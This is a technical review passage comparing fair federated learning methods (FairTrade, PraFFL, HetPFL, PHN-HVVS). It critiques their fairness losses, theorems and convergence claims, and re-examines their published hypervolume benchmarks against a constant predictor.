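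## Learning a full set of trade-offs for each client

Most of the methods so far return one model per training run. A bank that adds a fairness penalty to its loss has to choose the penalty's weight in advance, and a bank that uses FCFL has to choose a limit on the gap, such as 5 points. If the model refuses too many good borrowers or leaves too large a gap, the bank has to change the setting and train again. Producing twenty trade-offs takes twenty runs, and the other clients have to take part in each one. Researchers have tried to automate the search for a good setting, and to train a single network that can produce a model for any trade-off.

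### FairTrade tunes the fairness weight

Badar, Sikdar and colleagues (2024), in *FairTrade*, automate the search. Each client minimises its prediction loss plus ζ times a fairness penalty, and the server chooses ζ and the learning rate. Testing a setting is slow, so the server uses Bayesian optimisation, which decides what to try next from a statistical model of the results so far. In each communication round, the server:

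1. averages the clients' models and collects their balanced accuracies and demographic parity gaps through secure aggregation
2. fits one statistical model to each objective, to predict the results of untried settings and how uncertain those predictions are
3. picks the settings with the largest expected increase in hypervolume
4. asks the clients to test them, adds the results to its data, and repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

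The algorithm then carries the last settings it tried into the next communication round. As published, it has no step for picking the best settings, and it returns a single model rather than the range of trade-offs it explored. A bank that wanted a different balance would still have to run the algorithm again.

Badar and colleagues use balanced accuracy because ordinary accuracy can make a useless model look good. The table shows their results on the ADULT dataset, which was split at random among three clients.

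| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77% | 79% | 0.409 |
| FCFL | 80% | 62% | 0.092 |
| FedFB | 76% | 50% | 0.0005 |
| FairFed | 76% | 50% | 0.0008 |
| FairTrade | 76% | 77% | 0.001 |

FedFB, FairFed and FairTrade have the same accuracy and almost no gap between groups, but FedFB and FairFed do no better than a model that predicts a low income for everyone, while FairTrade keeps most of FedAvg's balanced accuracy. On KDD, which has about 15 negative labels for every positive one, always predicting "no" gives 94% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. FairTrade's accuracy is lower, at 87%, but its balanced accuracy is 82%.

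FairTrade's server guides the search with an average of the clients' gaps, weighted by their numbers of records, which can differ from the pooled gap. If Bank 1 approves everyone and Bank 2 approves nobody, this average is zero, although the pooled gap in the earlier example was 80 points. The average and pooled gaps should be close in the table above, because a random split gives the clients similar gender mixes.

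### What a weighted sum misses

Some trade-offs can't be reached with any fairness weight, just as some in the previous section couldn't be reached with any weights on the clients' losses. Suppose a bank can choose between three models whose error and unfairness losses are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on error and 1 − w on unfairness, their weighted sums are 1 − w, 0.6 and w. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so no weight selects the middle model.

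Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the general problem: a weighted sum misses every solution on the non-convex parts of a front. Here the middle model lies above the straight line between the other two. The weighted Tchebycheff function avoids this by looking only at the worse of the two losses, after adjusting each for the preference vector λ. The version that Ye and colleagues use is

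g(θ) = max(L₁(θ)/λ₁, L₂(θ)/λ₂)

With λ = (0.5, 0.5), the three models score 2, 1.2 and 2, so the middle one is best because it has the lowest score. It is also best for any other preference with λ₁ between 0.375 and 0.625.

This may not matter if the bank is allowed to decide partly by chance. If the losses are an error rate and a demographic parity gap, the bank could toss a coin for each applicant to choose between the first and third models. Its error rate would then be 0.5 and its gap at most 0.5, both better than the middle model's. In general, a weighted sum misses only models that some random mixture would match or beat. But applicants might object to a coin toss, as they might to the random decisions in Duan and colleagues' method.

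The Tchebycheff function is also harder to minimise. Its gradient jumps whenever the other loss becomes the larger one, so training can zigzag. According to Lin and colleagues, getting within ε of the minimum takes around 1/ε² steps for convex losses, compared with 1/ε for a smooth function. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps instead of 100, ignoring constant factors. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, as FCFL does.

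### A larger fairness entry can mean less fairness

Lin and colleagues subtract from each loss the best value it can reach, then multiply the result by that loss's preference, so a larger preference gives the objective more importance. Ye and colleagues divide by the preference, so a larger one gives the objective less importance.

Under division, the best model usually has L₁/λ₁ = L₂/λ₂, so its losses are in the same proportion as the entries of λ. With λ = (0.2, 0.8), the unfairness loss can be four times the prediction loss. A bank that entered 0.8 for fairness because it cared a lot about it would get one of the least fair models available.

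With two objectives, swapping the entries converts one convention into the other, because dividing by (0.2, 0.8) gives the same ranking as multiplying by (0.8, 0.2). The description of PraFFL makes the two conventions easy to confuse because it starts with a weighted sum, where a larger entry means more importance, and then switches to division.

### One network for every preference

Even with a better function to minimise, training a separate model for each preference takes many runs. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) instead train one hypernetwork for all preferences. At each training step, they draw a random preference, generate the model for it, measure that model's losses on a batch of data, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce those losses, combined according to the preference. After training, a user can enter any preference and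 get a model immediately.

This works if similar preferences have similar best models, because the hypernetwork can then generate models for preferences it wasn't trained on. Navon and colleagues prove that the best model changes smoothly with the preference near a solution, under a condition on the curvature of the loss. They report that their method was 10 to 50 times faster than training models separately. A hypernetwork can get stuck at a solution whose models are not even locally Pareto optimal, although Navon and colleagues did not find this in practice. A simple hypernetwork also grows in proportion to the model it generates, so for large models it may have to produce only some of the parameters, or produce them in pieces.

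### How PraFFL trains its hypernetworks

Ye and colleagues adapted the idea to federated learning in PraFFL. Each client has a private hypernetwork that uses the preference to generate the client-specific part of the model. The shared part never receives the preference as an input. They had first considered feeding the preference into a model along with each applicant's details, but an attacker who reconstructed training inputs could then have recovered the preferences too.

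One round of PraFFL works as follows:

1. The server sends the current shared part to the selected clients.
2. Each client generates a personal part for the preference (0.5, 0.5), holds it fixed, and trains the shared part to predict accurately.
3. The client holds the shared part fixed, draws 64 preferences at random, and trains its hypernetwork to lower their average Tchebycheff loss.
4. The client sends back only the shared part, and the server averages the versions it receives.

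Steps 2 and 3 split 30 local training epochs. Training the hypernetwork for more of these epochs gives a wider range of models but lowers their quality, because the shared part gets less training.

The shared part is trained only for accuracy, so any improvement in fairness has to come from the personal part. This could restrict the Pareto front. If the shared features mix information about repayment with information about gender, a small personal part may be unable to separate them.

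### What PraFFL's theorems guarantee

The main guarantee is that a model that minimises the Tchebycheff function is weakly Pareto optimal. If another model had lower losses on both objectives, both terms of the function would be lower, and so would their maximum. The first model would then not minimise the function.

Conversely, every weakly Pareto-optimal model is selected by some preference vector λ, which *The Multi-Objective Polynomial Optimization* (2021) proves by choosing the weights to fit the model's losses. Suppose the losses are 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = (0.75, 0.25), dividing each loss by its weight gives 0.4 for both. A model with a lower maximum would have to be better on both losses, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

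Each weakly Pareto-optimal model minimises the function for some preference, as Lin and colleagues put it. Ye and colleagues' lemma is too strong. They state that, for a given preference, a model is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimises the function. But the model at (0, 1) in the earlier example is Pareto optimal and does not minimise the function for the preference (0.5, 0.5).

A weakly optimal model can also be worse than necessary. Two models with losses of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1) both score 0.6 at (0.5, 0.5), even though the second dominates the first. If only one model reaches the minimum, it is Pareto optimal. Ye and colleagues also treat uniqueness as necessary for Pareto optimality, but two models with identical losses can both be Pareto optimal.

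Smoothing breaks ties like this one but can bring back the problem with the weighted sum. PraFFL's smooth version is

(1/γ) ln(exp(γL₁/λ₁) + exp(γL₂/λ₂))

where a larger γ makes it closer to the true maximum. Suppose the losses in the three-model example were a tenth as large: (0, 0.1), (0.06, 0.06) and (0.1, 0). With γ = 1 and λ = (0.5, 0.5), the models score 0.798, 0.813 and 0.798, so the middle one loses again. Ye and colleagues list γ = 1 among their settings but write the training step with the unsmoothed function, so it is unclear which one produced their results.

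These guarantees all assume that training finds the exact minimum for every preference, which neural network training doesn't ensure. They also cover only losses on the training data, so the trade-offs could be different for a bank's next applicants.

### Preferences that miss a client's front

PraFFL draws preferences uniformly at every client. With division, each preference defines a line from (0, 0), and the best model for that preference is where the line meets the front. If the line misses the front, the best model is one of the front's end points.

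Suppose Bank 1's front runs from losses of (0.4, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.1). Preferences meet this front when λ₁ is between 0.67 and 0.86. The best model is at (0.4, 0.2) for any smaller λ₁ and at (0.6, 0.1) for any larger λ₁. About 81% of uniform draws therefore train the hypernetwork to produce one of these two models, and 19% train it on the trade-offs in between.

Another bank could need different preferences. If Bank 2's front runs from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.6), the useful values of λ₁ are between 0.14 and 0.33. If both banks were trained on the range that suits Bank 1, Bank 2's hypernetwork would learn only one end of its front.

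### HetPFL learns which preferences to sample

Ye and Tang therefore give each client its own Dirichlet distribution for sampling preferences, with two adjustable parameters, α₁ and α₂. Increasing α₁ makes preferences with a large first entry more common, and increasing α₂ does the same for the second entry. Because the client's front is unknown, the client scores each sampled preference by the hypervolume contribution of the resulting model.

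At each step, the client draws four preferences, trains the hypernetwork on them, and then updates the sampling distribution. It can't always differentiate the hypervolume contribution, so it estimates the gradient from the sampled values:

gradient ≈ average of −HC(λ) × ∇ ln p(λ | α)

Here HC(λ) is the contribution, and p(λ | α) is the probability density of drawing λ. Moving α against this gradient makes preferences with high contributions more likely to be drawn.

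For example, suppose α = (1, 1), which gives a uniform distribution. The client draws (0.8, 0.2), whose model contributes 0.06, and (0.3, 0.7), whose model contributes 0.01. The gradient of ln p here is (1 + ln λ₁, 1 + ln λ₂), which is (0.78, −0.61) for the first draw and (−0.20, 0.64) for the second. Weighting these by the contributions and averaging gives (0.022, −0.015). The update therefore raises α₁ and lowers α₂, so the client will draw more preferences like (0.8, 0.2).

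On one client of the SYNTHETIC dataset, Ye and Tang show that the learned distribution concentrates on directions that meet the Pareto front, while PraFFL samples many directions that miss it.

The estimate is noisy with only four samples, and each model's contribution depends on the other three. Two nearly identical models each contribute almost nothing, even if both are good. The estimate also depends on the reference point. HetPFL uses (1, 1), and the banks' models A, B and C showed that such a distant point favours the ends of a front. This may help explain a weakness Ye and Tang report on COMPAS, where the front has two separate pieces. Compared with PraFFL, HetPFL's sampling favoured the ends and neglected the middle, which they attribute to a distribution with only one peak.

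### Merging the clients' hypernetworks

Sampling better preferences improves each client's own models, but a group of hospitals might also want one set of models to share. After the last round, HetPFL combines the clients' hypernetworks using a small network called FusionNet. For each preference, FusionNet outputs one weight per client, and the server uses these to compute a weighted sum of the hypernetworks' parameters. The combined hypernetwork then generates the shared model for that preference. The server trains FusionNet to minimise the Tchebycheff loss, averaged over the clients.

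The weights can change with the preference because clients may be good at different trade-offs. If Bank 1's hypernetwork produces the most accurate models and Bank 2's the fairest, FusionNet can rely on Bank 1 when the preference favors accuracy and on Bank 2 when it favors fairness.

However, adding up parameters is risky when clients have trained their networks separately. Two hypernetworks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders, and their average may compute a different function. HetPFL's clients never exchange hypernetworks during training, so nothing keeps the units in the same order. FusionNet can reduce this problem by giving nearly all the weight to one client, but the shared model then uses little of what the others learned.

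This stage also gives up some of PraFFL's privacy. PraFFL keeps each hypernetwork at its client so that nobody else learns the client's preferences. In HetPFL, the server receives the hypernetworks as well as the per-record data described earlier, so it could generate any of a client's models and work out the whole trade-off curve for that client.

The clients could instead receive the combined hypernetwork, calculate the gradients on their own records, and return only those. This would keep the records' features and labels off the server, but the server would still hold every hypernetwork.

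### Whether the convergence proofs apply

Both methods have proofs that training converges, but the proofs assume a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point and at least a minimum amount of curvature everywhere. Neural network losses don't meet this condition. Swapping two hidden units in a hypernetwork changes its parameters but not its output, so there is usually more than one best setting. PraFFL's fairness loss isn't strongly convex even for a simple model, because every constant predictor has a fairness loss of zero.

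For HetPFL, Ye and Tang bound the squared distance between the trained hypernetwork and the best one. Some terms in the bound shrink as training continues, but this part remains:

σ₁²/μ₁² + c₁²L²/μ₁³ + G₃²/μ₁²

In this expression, μ₁ is the minimum curvature, G₃ is the largest gradient that the assumptions allow, and the other symbols are also constants. The proof therefore doesn't show that training reaches the best hypernetwork, however long it lasts.

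The last term weakens the result further. If a loss has a curvature of at least μ₁ and no gradient larger than G₃, every point is within G₃/μ₁ of the minimum. The squared distance is therefore at most G₃²/μ₁² even for an untrained hypernetwork. The constant that remains after training is at least that large, so the bound never improves on what the assumptions already imply.

The claimed convergence rates also have problems. Ye and Tang describe HetPFL's convergence as linear, meaning that each round cuts the error by at least a fixed proportion, but they also give the rate as 1/t, which is slower. Halving an error every round reduces it to about a thousandth after ten rounds, while a rate of 1/t reduces it only to a tenth. For PraFFL, Ye and colleagues give a rate of log(1/t), which is negative after the first round and so can't bound a squared distance. The experiments are better evidence,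 and in them HetPFL converged faster than PraFFL on the clients' validation data.

### Losses that stand in for errors and gaps

The evaluation uses error rates and demographic parity gaps, but neither changes smoothly with a model's parameters. An applicant's score can move from 0.51 to 0.90 without changing the decision, while a move from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses it. Both methods therefore train with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions most, in place of the error rate, and with a measure of how scores vary with group membership in place of the parity gap.

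PraFFL's fairness loss for one record is

[(a − ā)(s − s̄)]²

where a is the person's group, coded as 0 or 1, s is the model's score, and ā and s̄ are the client's averages. Consider a bank with equal numbers of men and women, where half of each group would repay. One model scores people who would repay at 0.9 and everyone else at 0.1. It approves half of each group, so its gap is zero, but every record has a fairness loss of (0.5 × 0.4)² = 0.04. Another model scores every man at 0.6 and every woman at 0.4. If it approves scores above 0.5, it approves all the men and none of the women, yet its fairness loss is only (0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.0025.

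As written, the loss can be 16 times higher for a perfectly fair model than for a completely unfair one. It penalises all variation in scores, including the variation that separates good borrowers from bad ones, which pushes the model towards giving everyone the same score. Averaging over the records before squaring would rank the two models correctly in this example.

Averaged over the bank's records, HetPFL's formula gives 0 for the fair model and 0.05 for the unfair one, so it ranks them correctly. But the formula has no square, so the average is negative if men are coded as 1 and the model favours women. The Tchebycheff function uses only the larger term, so it would then ignore the unfairness. The loss can also be small when the gap is large. Scores of 0.51 for men and 0.49 for women would give a loss of just 0.005 with a gap of 100 points.

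Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the training losses are not equivalent to the final measures, and suggest closer approximations as future work. On SYNTHETIC, Ye and Tang found that the lines connecting preferences to results sometimes crossed, which they attribute mainly to this mismatch. A bank that shifted its preference towards fairness could therefore get a less fair model.

### Training time

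Ye and colleagues compare how training time grows with the number of preferences, κ. PraFFL's training time is O(1), so it doesn't depend on κ. LFT+Ensemble, LFT+FedAvg, Agnosticfair, FairFed and FedFB take O(κ) time because each preference needs another training run. Ye and Tang describe the same pattern in a timing test on COMPAS, where HetPFL's training time is also O(1).

A single PraFFL run may still be slow. If it took as long as five runs of FairFed, it would save time only for a bank that wanted more than five trade-offs. Each hypernetwork update also evaluates 64 preferences, although the client can reuse the shared features for all of them.

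The comparison also leaves out post-processing, which likewise needs only one training run. With Duan and colleagues' method, each new fairness limit requires only solving another small linear program.

PraFFL's main practical advantage is that a client can choose a different trade-off after training without involving the other clients again. Ye and colleagues give the example of a social media platform where some users want the most relevant videos and others want recommendations free of racial bias. The example does not fit demographic parity well, because demographic parity describes how a model treats a population. If users chose different models, the platform's overall gap would depend on which users chose which model.

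### Spreading preferences with a Voronoi grid

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Voronoi-grid-based Pareto Front Learning and Its Application to Collaborative Federated Learning*, take another approach to covering the front. Spacing preferences evenly is difficult with many objectives. A regular grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 preferences for two objectives, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten.

The PHN-HVVS method divides the space of preferences into a chosen number of Voronoi cells. Each cell contains every preference closer to its central point than to any other cell's. To make the cells equal in size, the method scatters random points over the space and counts how many fall into each cell. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best candidates, then moves the central points until the counts are as even as possible. Training draws preferences from all the cells.

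With only two objectives, the method skips the Voronoi grid and divides the range of directions evenly. For a bank weighing errors against a demographic parity gap, the more relevant part is the training loss. It rewards a high hypervolume for the whole set of models and penalises each model's distance from a line that depends on its preference. For a preference (r₁, r₂) and losses (L₁, L₂), the distance is

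|(L₁ − L₂) − (r₁ − r₂)| / √2

The preference therefore sets the difference between the two losses, whereas in PraFFL it sets their ratio. With a preference of (0.7, 0.3), the penalty is zero when the first loss is 0.4 higher than the second. As in PraFFL, a larger fairness entry allows more unfairness.

The two banks with losses θ² and (θ − 1)² from the previous section show why this can help. With the Tchebycheff function, preferences with a first entry between 0.1 and 0.9 give θ between 0.25 and 0.75, so 80% of evenly spaced preferences fall in the middle half of the front. With the distance penalty at zero, θ equals r₁, so evenly spaced preferences give evenly spaced models. Chen and colleagues use the same pair of losses as one of their test problems. They found that solutions from Tchebycheff hypernetworks clustered in the middle of convex fronts like this one, while solutions from weighted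 sums went to the ends of concave fronts.

A client's front may still lie in only a few directions, so an even spread doesn't solve the problem HetPFL addresses. PHN-HVVS's gains over other hypernetworks were also uneven. On a task with seven objectives, predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, it had a hypervolume of 0.939, compared with 0.726 for the Tchebycheff version and 0.929 for an earlier method that also maximises hypervolume. The difference between PHN-HVVS and the earlier method was smaller than either method's standard deviation.

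In their federated experiments, Chen and colleagues treat the losses of ten clients as separate objectives, so the results concern client performance rather than group fairness. They use the hypernetwork to find the preference vector that works best for each client. The vector's entries estimate how useful the other clients' data are to that client. Using PHN-HVVS for this step raised accuracy on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images from 47.1% to 58.4% with one collaboration method, but changed it by less than 2 points with another. On hospital records, it raised the average score for predicting deaths from 74.8 to 79.8 (50 is chance), but predictions got worse for three of the ten hospitals.

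## What the published hypervolume comparisons show

PraFFL and HetPFL can both generate a model for any preference after a single training run. The main evidence that these models offer good trade-offs is a benchmark by Ye and Tang, who compared HetPFL with PraFFL and six other methods on SYNTHETIC, COMPAS, BANK and ADULT. HetPFL had the highest local and global hypervolume on all four datasets, but some of the differences are very small, and several of the other methods scored no better than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

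### The benchmark

Ye and Tang used two clients for COMPAS and ADULT and three for SYNTHETIC and BANK. They followed the evaluation procedure described earlier, with 1,000 models each from HetPFL and PraFFL, the reference point (1, 1) and three training runs. They describe the other six methods as follows:

- LFT+Ensemble trains a fair model at each client and then combines the models.
- LFT+FedAvg also applies fairness constraints at each client, but the server averages the models during training.
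- AgnosticFair uses kernel functions to give each training record a weight in both the prediction loss and the fairness constraint.
- FairFed takes fairness into account when the server combines the clients' models.
- FedFB changes how often training samples each group, drawing more records from groups that the model serves badly.
- EquiFL adds a fairness term to each client's loss and lets each client keep a personal layer of the model.

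Each cell in the table gives the local score, then the global one.

| Method | ADULT | BANK | COMPAS | SYNTHETIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFT+Ensemble | 0.760 / 0.764 | 0.890 / 0.881 | 0.514 / 0.555 | 0.425 / 0.479 |
| LFT+FedAvg | 0.765 / 0.501 | 0.891 / 0.138 | 0.505 / 0.514 | 0.700 / 0.468 |
| AgnosticFair | 0.780 / 0.783 | 0.887 / 0.880 | 0.499 / 0.550 | 0.492 / 0.537 |
| FairFed | 0.267 / 0.270 | 0.889 / 0.878 | 0.418 / 0.434 | 0.339 / 0.367 |
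| FedFB | 0.759 / 0.763 | 0.893 / 0.883 | 0.505 / 0.517 | 0.567 / 0.608 |
| EquiFL | 0.761 / 0.764 | 0.892 / 0.882 | 0.564 / 0.526 | 0.642 / 0.604 |
| PraFFL | 0.766 / 0.750 | 0.901 / 0.895 | 0.599 / 0.613 | 0.800 / 0.716 |
| HetPFL | 0.783 / 0.846 | 0.904 / 0.898 | 0.623 / 0.626 | 0.830 / 0.827 |

Ye and Tang report that HetPFL improves on the best baseline by an average of about 1.75% in local hypervolume and 5.5% in global hypervolume. These figures are close to its average lead over PraFFL, 0.019 locally and 0.056 globally. Over 90% of the global lead comes from the SYNTHETIC and ADULT datasets. On BANK, HetPFL leads by only 0.003 on both measures.

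PraFFL is not always HetPFL's strongest competitor. On ADULT, AgnosticFair scored higher than PraFFL both locally and globally, and AgnosticFair's local score was only 0.003 below HetPFL's.

### Heterogeneity and adaptive sampling

Ye and Tang also tested the methods on SYNTHETIC at three levels of heterogeneity, where a smaller parameter means more uneven clients.

| Heterogeneity parameter | PraFFL local | HetPFL local | PraFFL global | HetPFL global |
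|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.707 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.806 | 0.744 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 0.789 | 0.810 | 0.768 | 0.817 |

HetPFL's local lead over PraFFL was smallest when the clients differed most, at 0.006, compared with 0.025 and 0.021 at the other two levels of client difference. This is surprising because HetPFL adapts its sampling to each client's front, which should help most when the clients differ most. Adaptive sampling may help mainly because each front covers a narrow range of directions, which can happen even when all the clients are alike.

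The global results fit the motivation for HetPFL better. PraFFL's global score fell as the clients became more uneven, while HetPFL's stayed between 0.79 and 0.82.

The LFT+FedAvg baseline has a global score of 0.468 at all three levels of this test and in the main benchmark, and the AgnosticFair baseline has 0.537 throughout. This is odd, because dividing the data differently should change what the clients learn, at least slightly. The differences in the data may not have affected the models, or the tables may repeat a single result.

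### Whether local and global quality conflict

Ye and Tang write that the objectives for local and global Pareto fronts are "inherently conflicting", so a method can't be optimal for both. Their ablation study provides some evidence on this. It removes parts of HetPFL to measure what each contributes. The parts are adaptive sampling of preferences and FusionNet, which merges the clients' hypernetworks.

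| Version | ADULT | BANK | COMPAS | SYNTHETIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.766 / 0.750 | 0.901 / 0.895 | 0.599 / 0.613 | 0.800 / 0.719 |
| Fusion only | 0.766 / 0.846 | 0.901 / 0.896 | 0.599 / 0.639 | 0.800 / 0.793 |
| Adaptive sampling only | 0.783 / 0.813 | 0.904 / 0.886 | 0.623 / 0.624 | 0.830 / 0.825 |
| Both parts | 0.783 / 0.846 | 0.904 / 0.898 | 0.623 / 0.626 | 0.830 / 0.827 |

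Fusion happens after the clients finish training, so it can't affect the local scores. It raises the global score in all eight comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.096.

Adaptive sampling raises the local score on every dataset but lowers the global score in two of eight comparisons. Without fusion, it raises the global score on SYNTHETIC, COMPAS and ADULT and lowers it on BANK, from 0.895 to 0.886. With fusion, it raises the global score on SYNTHETIC and slightly on BANK, makes no difference on ADULT, and lowers it on COMPAS, from 0.639 to 0.626.

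These two decreases are too small to establish a conflict, especially as the study doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs. A conflict is possible in principle, since the best model can differ from client to client. But in these experiments, the local and global scores usually improved together.

The COMPAS result also shows that the complete method doesn't always perform best. On that dataset, a hospital network that needed only shared models could have done better with uniform sampling and fusion.

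On ADULT, HetPFL's shared models score 0.846 on the pooled data, while the clients' own models average 0.783 on local data, even though personalised models should suit their own clients at least as well as shared ones. Differences between the local and pooled data may not explain much of this gap, since AgnosticFair and FedFB score nearly the same on both. The clients might therefore get better trade-offs by using the shared models instead of their own. Ye and Tang don't report how the shared models perform at each client, which would show whether this is true.

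Fusion also has an advantage over the baselines because the server trains FusionNet on data from every client's records. Some of HetPFL's global lead could come from this extra access.

### The score of a constant predictor

Neither paper includes a constant predictor in its comparison. A constant predictor has no demographic parity gap, so with the reference point (1, 1) its hypervolume is 1 minus its error rate. If it always predicts "no", its hypervolume is 1 minus the share of positive labels.

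The shares given earlier for ADULT and COMPAS are for cleaned data. Ye and Tang list the sizes of the full files, where 23.9% of people in ADULT have high incomes and 45.1% of defendants in COMPAS reoffend. In BANK, 11.7% of customers subscribe. Predicting "no" for everyone therefore scores 0.761 on ADULT, 0.549 on COMPAS and 0.883 on BANK. Using the cleaned data would lower the first two scores by less than 0.01. The choice of positive label doesn't affect the scores, because swapping the labels changes neither the error rate nor the gap.

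The share of positives in SYNTHETIC depends on the generator's settings. But with only two possible outcomes, the best constant predictor always picks the more common one, so its accuracy is at least 0.5.

| Global hypervolume | ADULT | BANK | COMPAS | SYNTHETIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor (calculated) | 0.761 | 0.883 | 0.549 | at least 0.500 |
| Best baseline other than PraFFL | 0.783 | 0.883 | 0.555 | 0.608 |
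| PraFFL | 0.750 | 0.895 | 0.613 | 0.716 |
| HetPFL | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.626 | 0.827 |

The six baselines other than PraFFL have 18 global scores across the three real datasets. Only AgnosticFair's score on ADULT is more than 0.01 above the constant predictor's. PraFFL's 1,000 models score slightly below the constant predictor on ADULT.

HetPFL beats the constant predictor on all four datasets, but a high score can overstate how much it achieves. On BANK, HetPFL scores 0.898, while the constant predictor scores 0.883 without using the customer's details. HetPFL covers about 13% of the area that the constant predictor leaves uncovered on BANK, 17% on COMPAS and 36% on ADULT. No method can cover all of that area, so these percentages don't show how close HetPFL is to the best possible result.

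A method that scores near the constant predictor may still have produced a useful model. For example, a model with an error rate of 0.16 and a gap of 0.09 on ADULT would score 0.764, the same as EquiFL and LFT+Ensemble. But in FairTrade's experiments, FedFB and FairFed did no better than a constant predictor on ADULT. Reporting balanced accuracy would show whether the same thing happened here.

The lowest scores suggest a different failure, since they are close to what a model would score by giving everyone the same prediction. Predicting a high income for everyone in ADULT would score 0.239, not far below FairFed's 0.270. Predicting that every BANK customer will subscribe would score 0.117, close to LFT+FedAvg's 0.138. But the accuracy and gaps that two other papers report for FairFed on ADULT imply scores of about 0.75 and 0.76, so its low score in this benchmark may come from the settings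 or the implementation rather than the method.

### One model against a thousand

The six baselines produce one model per training run, and Ye and Tang don't state how many settings of each they tried. If each baseline contributes only one model, its score is (1 − error rate) × (1 − gap), which puts it at a large disadvantage against a set of 1,000 models.

Adding a few models to a set can change its hypervolume a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of FedFACT on ADULT, ordinary FedAvg was 84.5% accurate with a global gap of 0.177, and FedFACT's post-processed model was 82.7% accurate with a gap of 0.013. The table gives the hypervolume of several small sets built from these two models and the constant predictor.

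| Set of models on ADULT | Global hypervolume |
|---|---|
| FedAvg alone | 0.695 |
| FedFACT's post-processed model alone | 0.816 |
| FedAvg and the constant predictor | 0.830 |
| FedAvg, the constant predictor and random mixtures of the two | 0.838 |
| FedAvg, FedFACT's model and the constant predictor | 0.841 |
| HetPFL, 1,000 models | 0.846 |

The third score is the 0.761 that the constant predictor covers plus the strip that FedAvg adds. FedAvg has an error rate of 0.155 and a gap of 0.177, and the constant predictor's error rate is 0.239, so the strip's area is (0.239 − 0.155) × (1 − 0.177) = 0.069. The mixtures in the next row use FedAvg for a random share of people and predict a low income for the rest. Their error rates and gaps lie on a straight line between those of the two original models, which adds a triangle of area 0.007.

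FedAvg has no fairness training, but combining it with the constant predictor and random mixtures of the two gives a hypervolume within 0.01 of HetPFL's on ADULT. A method can therefore reach a high hypervolume on this dataset without learning a whole front. HetPFL may still be more useful in practice, since a bank might reject random decisions and HetPFL may offer better trade-offs in the range the bank cares about.

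The comparison is approximate, because the scores come from different papers with different clients and test data. Ye and Tang's gap measure can't be larger than the difference between two groups, so using it would either raise these sets' scores or leave them unchanged.

On COMPAS, a similar calculation is even less favourable to HetPFL. In the FedFACT tests, FedAvg had an accuracy of 69.7% and a gap of 0.277, which gives a hypervolume of 0.656 when combined with the constant predictor, compared with HetPFL's 0.626. But in Su and colleagues' experiments, FedMGDA+ had an accuracy of 63.5% and a gap of 0.136, which gives 0.623 with the constant predictor, just below HetPFL's figure. The quality of the underlying classifier clearly matters, and HetPFL's shared part is a very small network, two layers of four units each, which may limit how well it predicts. Including ordinary FedAvg among the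 baselines would have helped to separate the effect of the classifier from that of the fairness method.

A set with a larger hypervolume can still contain models that are worse than a baseline model. In Ye and colleagues' results, baseline models dominate some of PraFFL's 1,000 models but not others, so for some preferences a client would be better off with a baseline.

### Different scores for the same method

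PraFFL's scores in the HetPFL benchmark differ considerably from those in its own paper, although Ye and Tang worked on both. Each cell again gives the local score, then the global one.

| Result | ADULT | BANK | COMPAS | SYNTHETIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraFFL, own paper | 0.834 / 0.828 | 0.895 / 0.889 | 0.631 / 0.629 | 0.778 / 0.763 |
| PraFFL, HetPFL benchmark | 0.766 / 0.750 | 0.901 / 0.895 | 0.599 / 0.613 | 0.800 / 0.716 |
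| HetPFL | 0.783 / 0.846 | 0.904 / 0.898 | 0.623 / 0.626 | 0.830 / 0.827 |

In its own benchmark, HetPFL beats PraFFL in all eight comparisons. Against PraFFL's original scores, it loses three (both on COMPAS and the local one on ADULT). In five of the eight comparisons, PraFFL's scores in the two papers differ by more than HetPFL's lead.

A change in the ADULT test data is unlikely to explain the drop in PraFFL's score from 0.828 to 0.750. AgnosticFair's global score on ADULT is 0.783 in both papers, and the global scores of LFT+Ensemble, FedFB and FairFed differ by at most 0.001. LFT+FedAvg's score fell from 0.768 to 0.501, but the PraFFL paper lists 0.501 as a local score of LFT+Ensemble, so this drop may only reflect a labelling error.

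Different training settings could explain the fall in PraFFL's score. Ye and colleagues trained PraFFL for 10 rounds and sampled 64 preferences for each update of the hypernetwork. The HetPFL experiments used 15 rounds and four preferences. Ye and Tang don't list separate settings for PraFFL, but if they also used four preferences for it, each update would have been noisier than in the original tests.

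The labels "local" and "global" are also unreliable for some baselines. Besides the conflict over the two LFT methods described earlier, the PraFFL paper reports 0.642, 0.564 and 0.761 as EquiFL's global scores on SYNTHETIC, COMPAS and ADULT, while the HetPFL paper reports the same numbers as its local scores. Within the PraFFL paper, LFT+Ensemble's four global scores are identical to LFT+FedAvg's four local ones. FairFed's local and global scores match to three decimal places on each dataset. Since pooling changes both the error rates and the gaps, four exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. These errors don't affect PraFFL's or HetPFL's own scores, but they make it hard to tell whether any of these baselines works better locally or globally.

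An earlier version of the PraFFL paper reports hypervolumes on a different scale: 0.971 on SYNTHETIC, 0.772 on COMPAS, 1.1 on BANK and 1.01 on ADULT. No set of models can score above 1 with the reference point (1, 1), because error rates and fairness gaps can't be negative. A reference point of (1.1, 1.1), which allows scores of up to 1.21, would fit these results.

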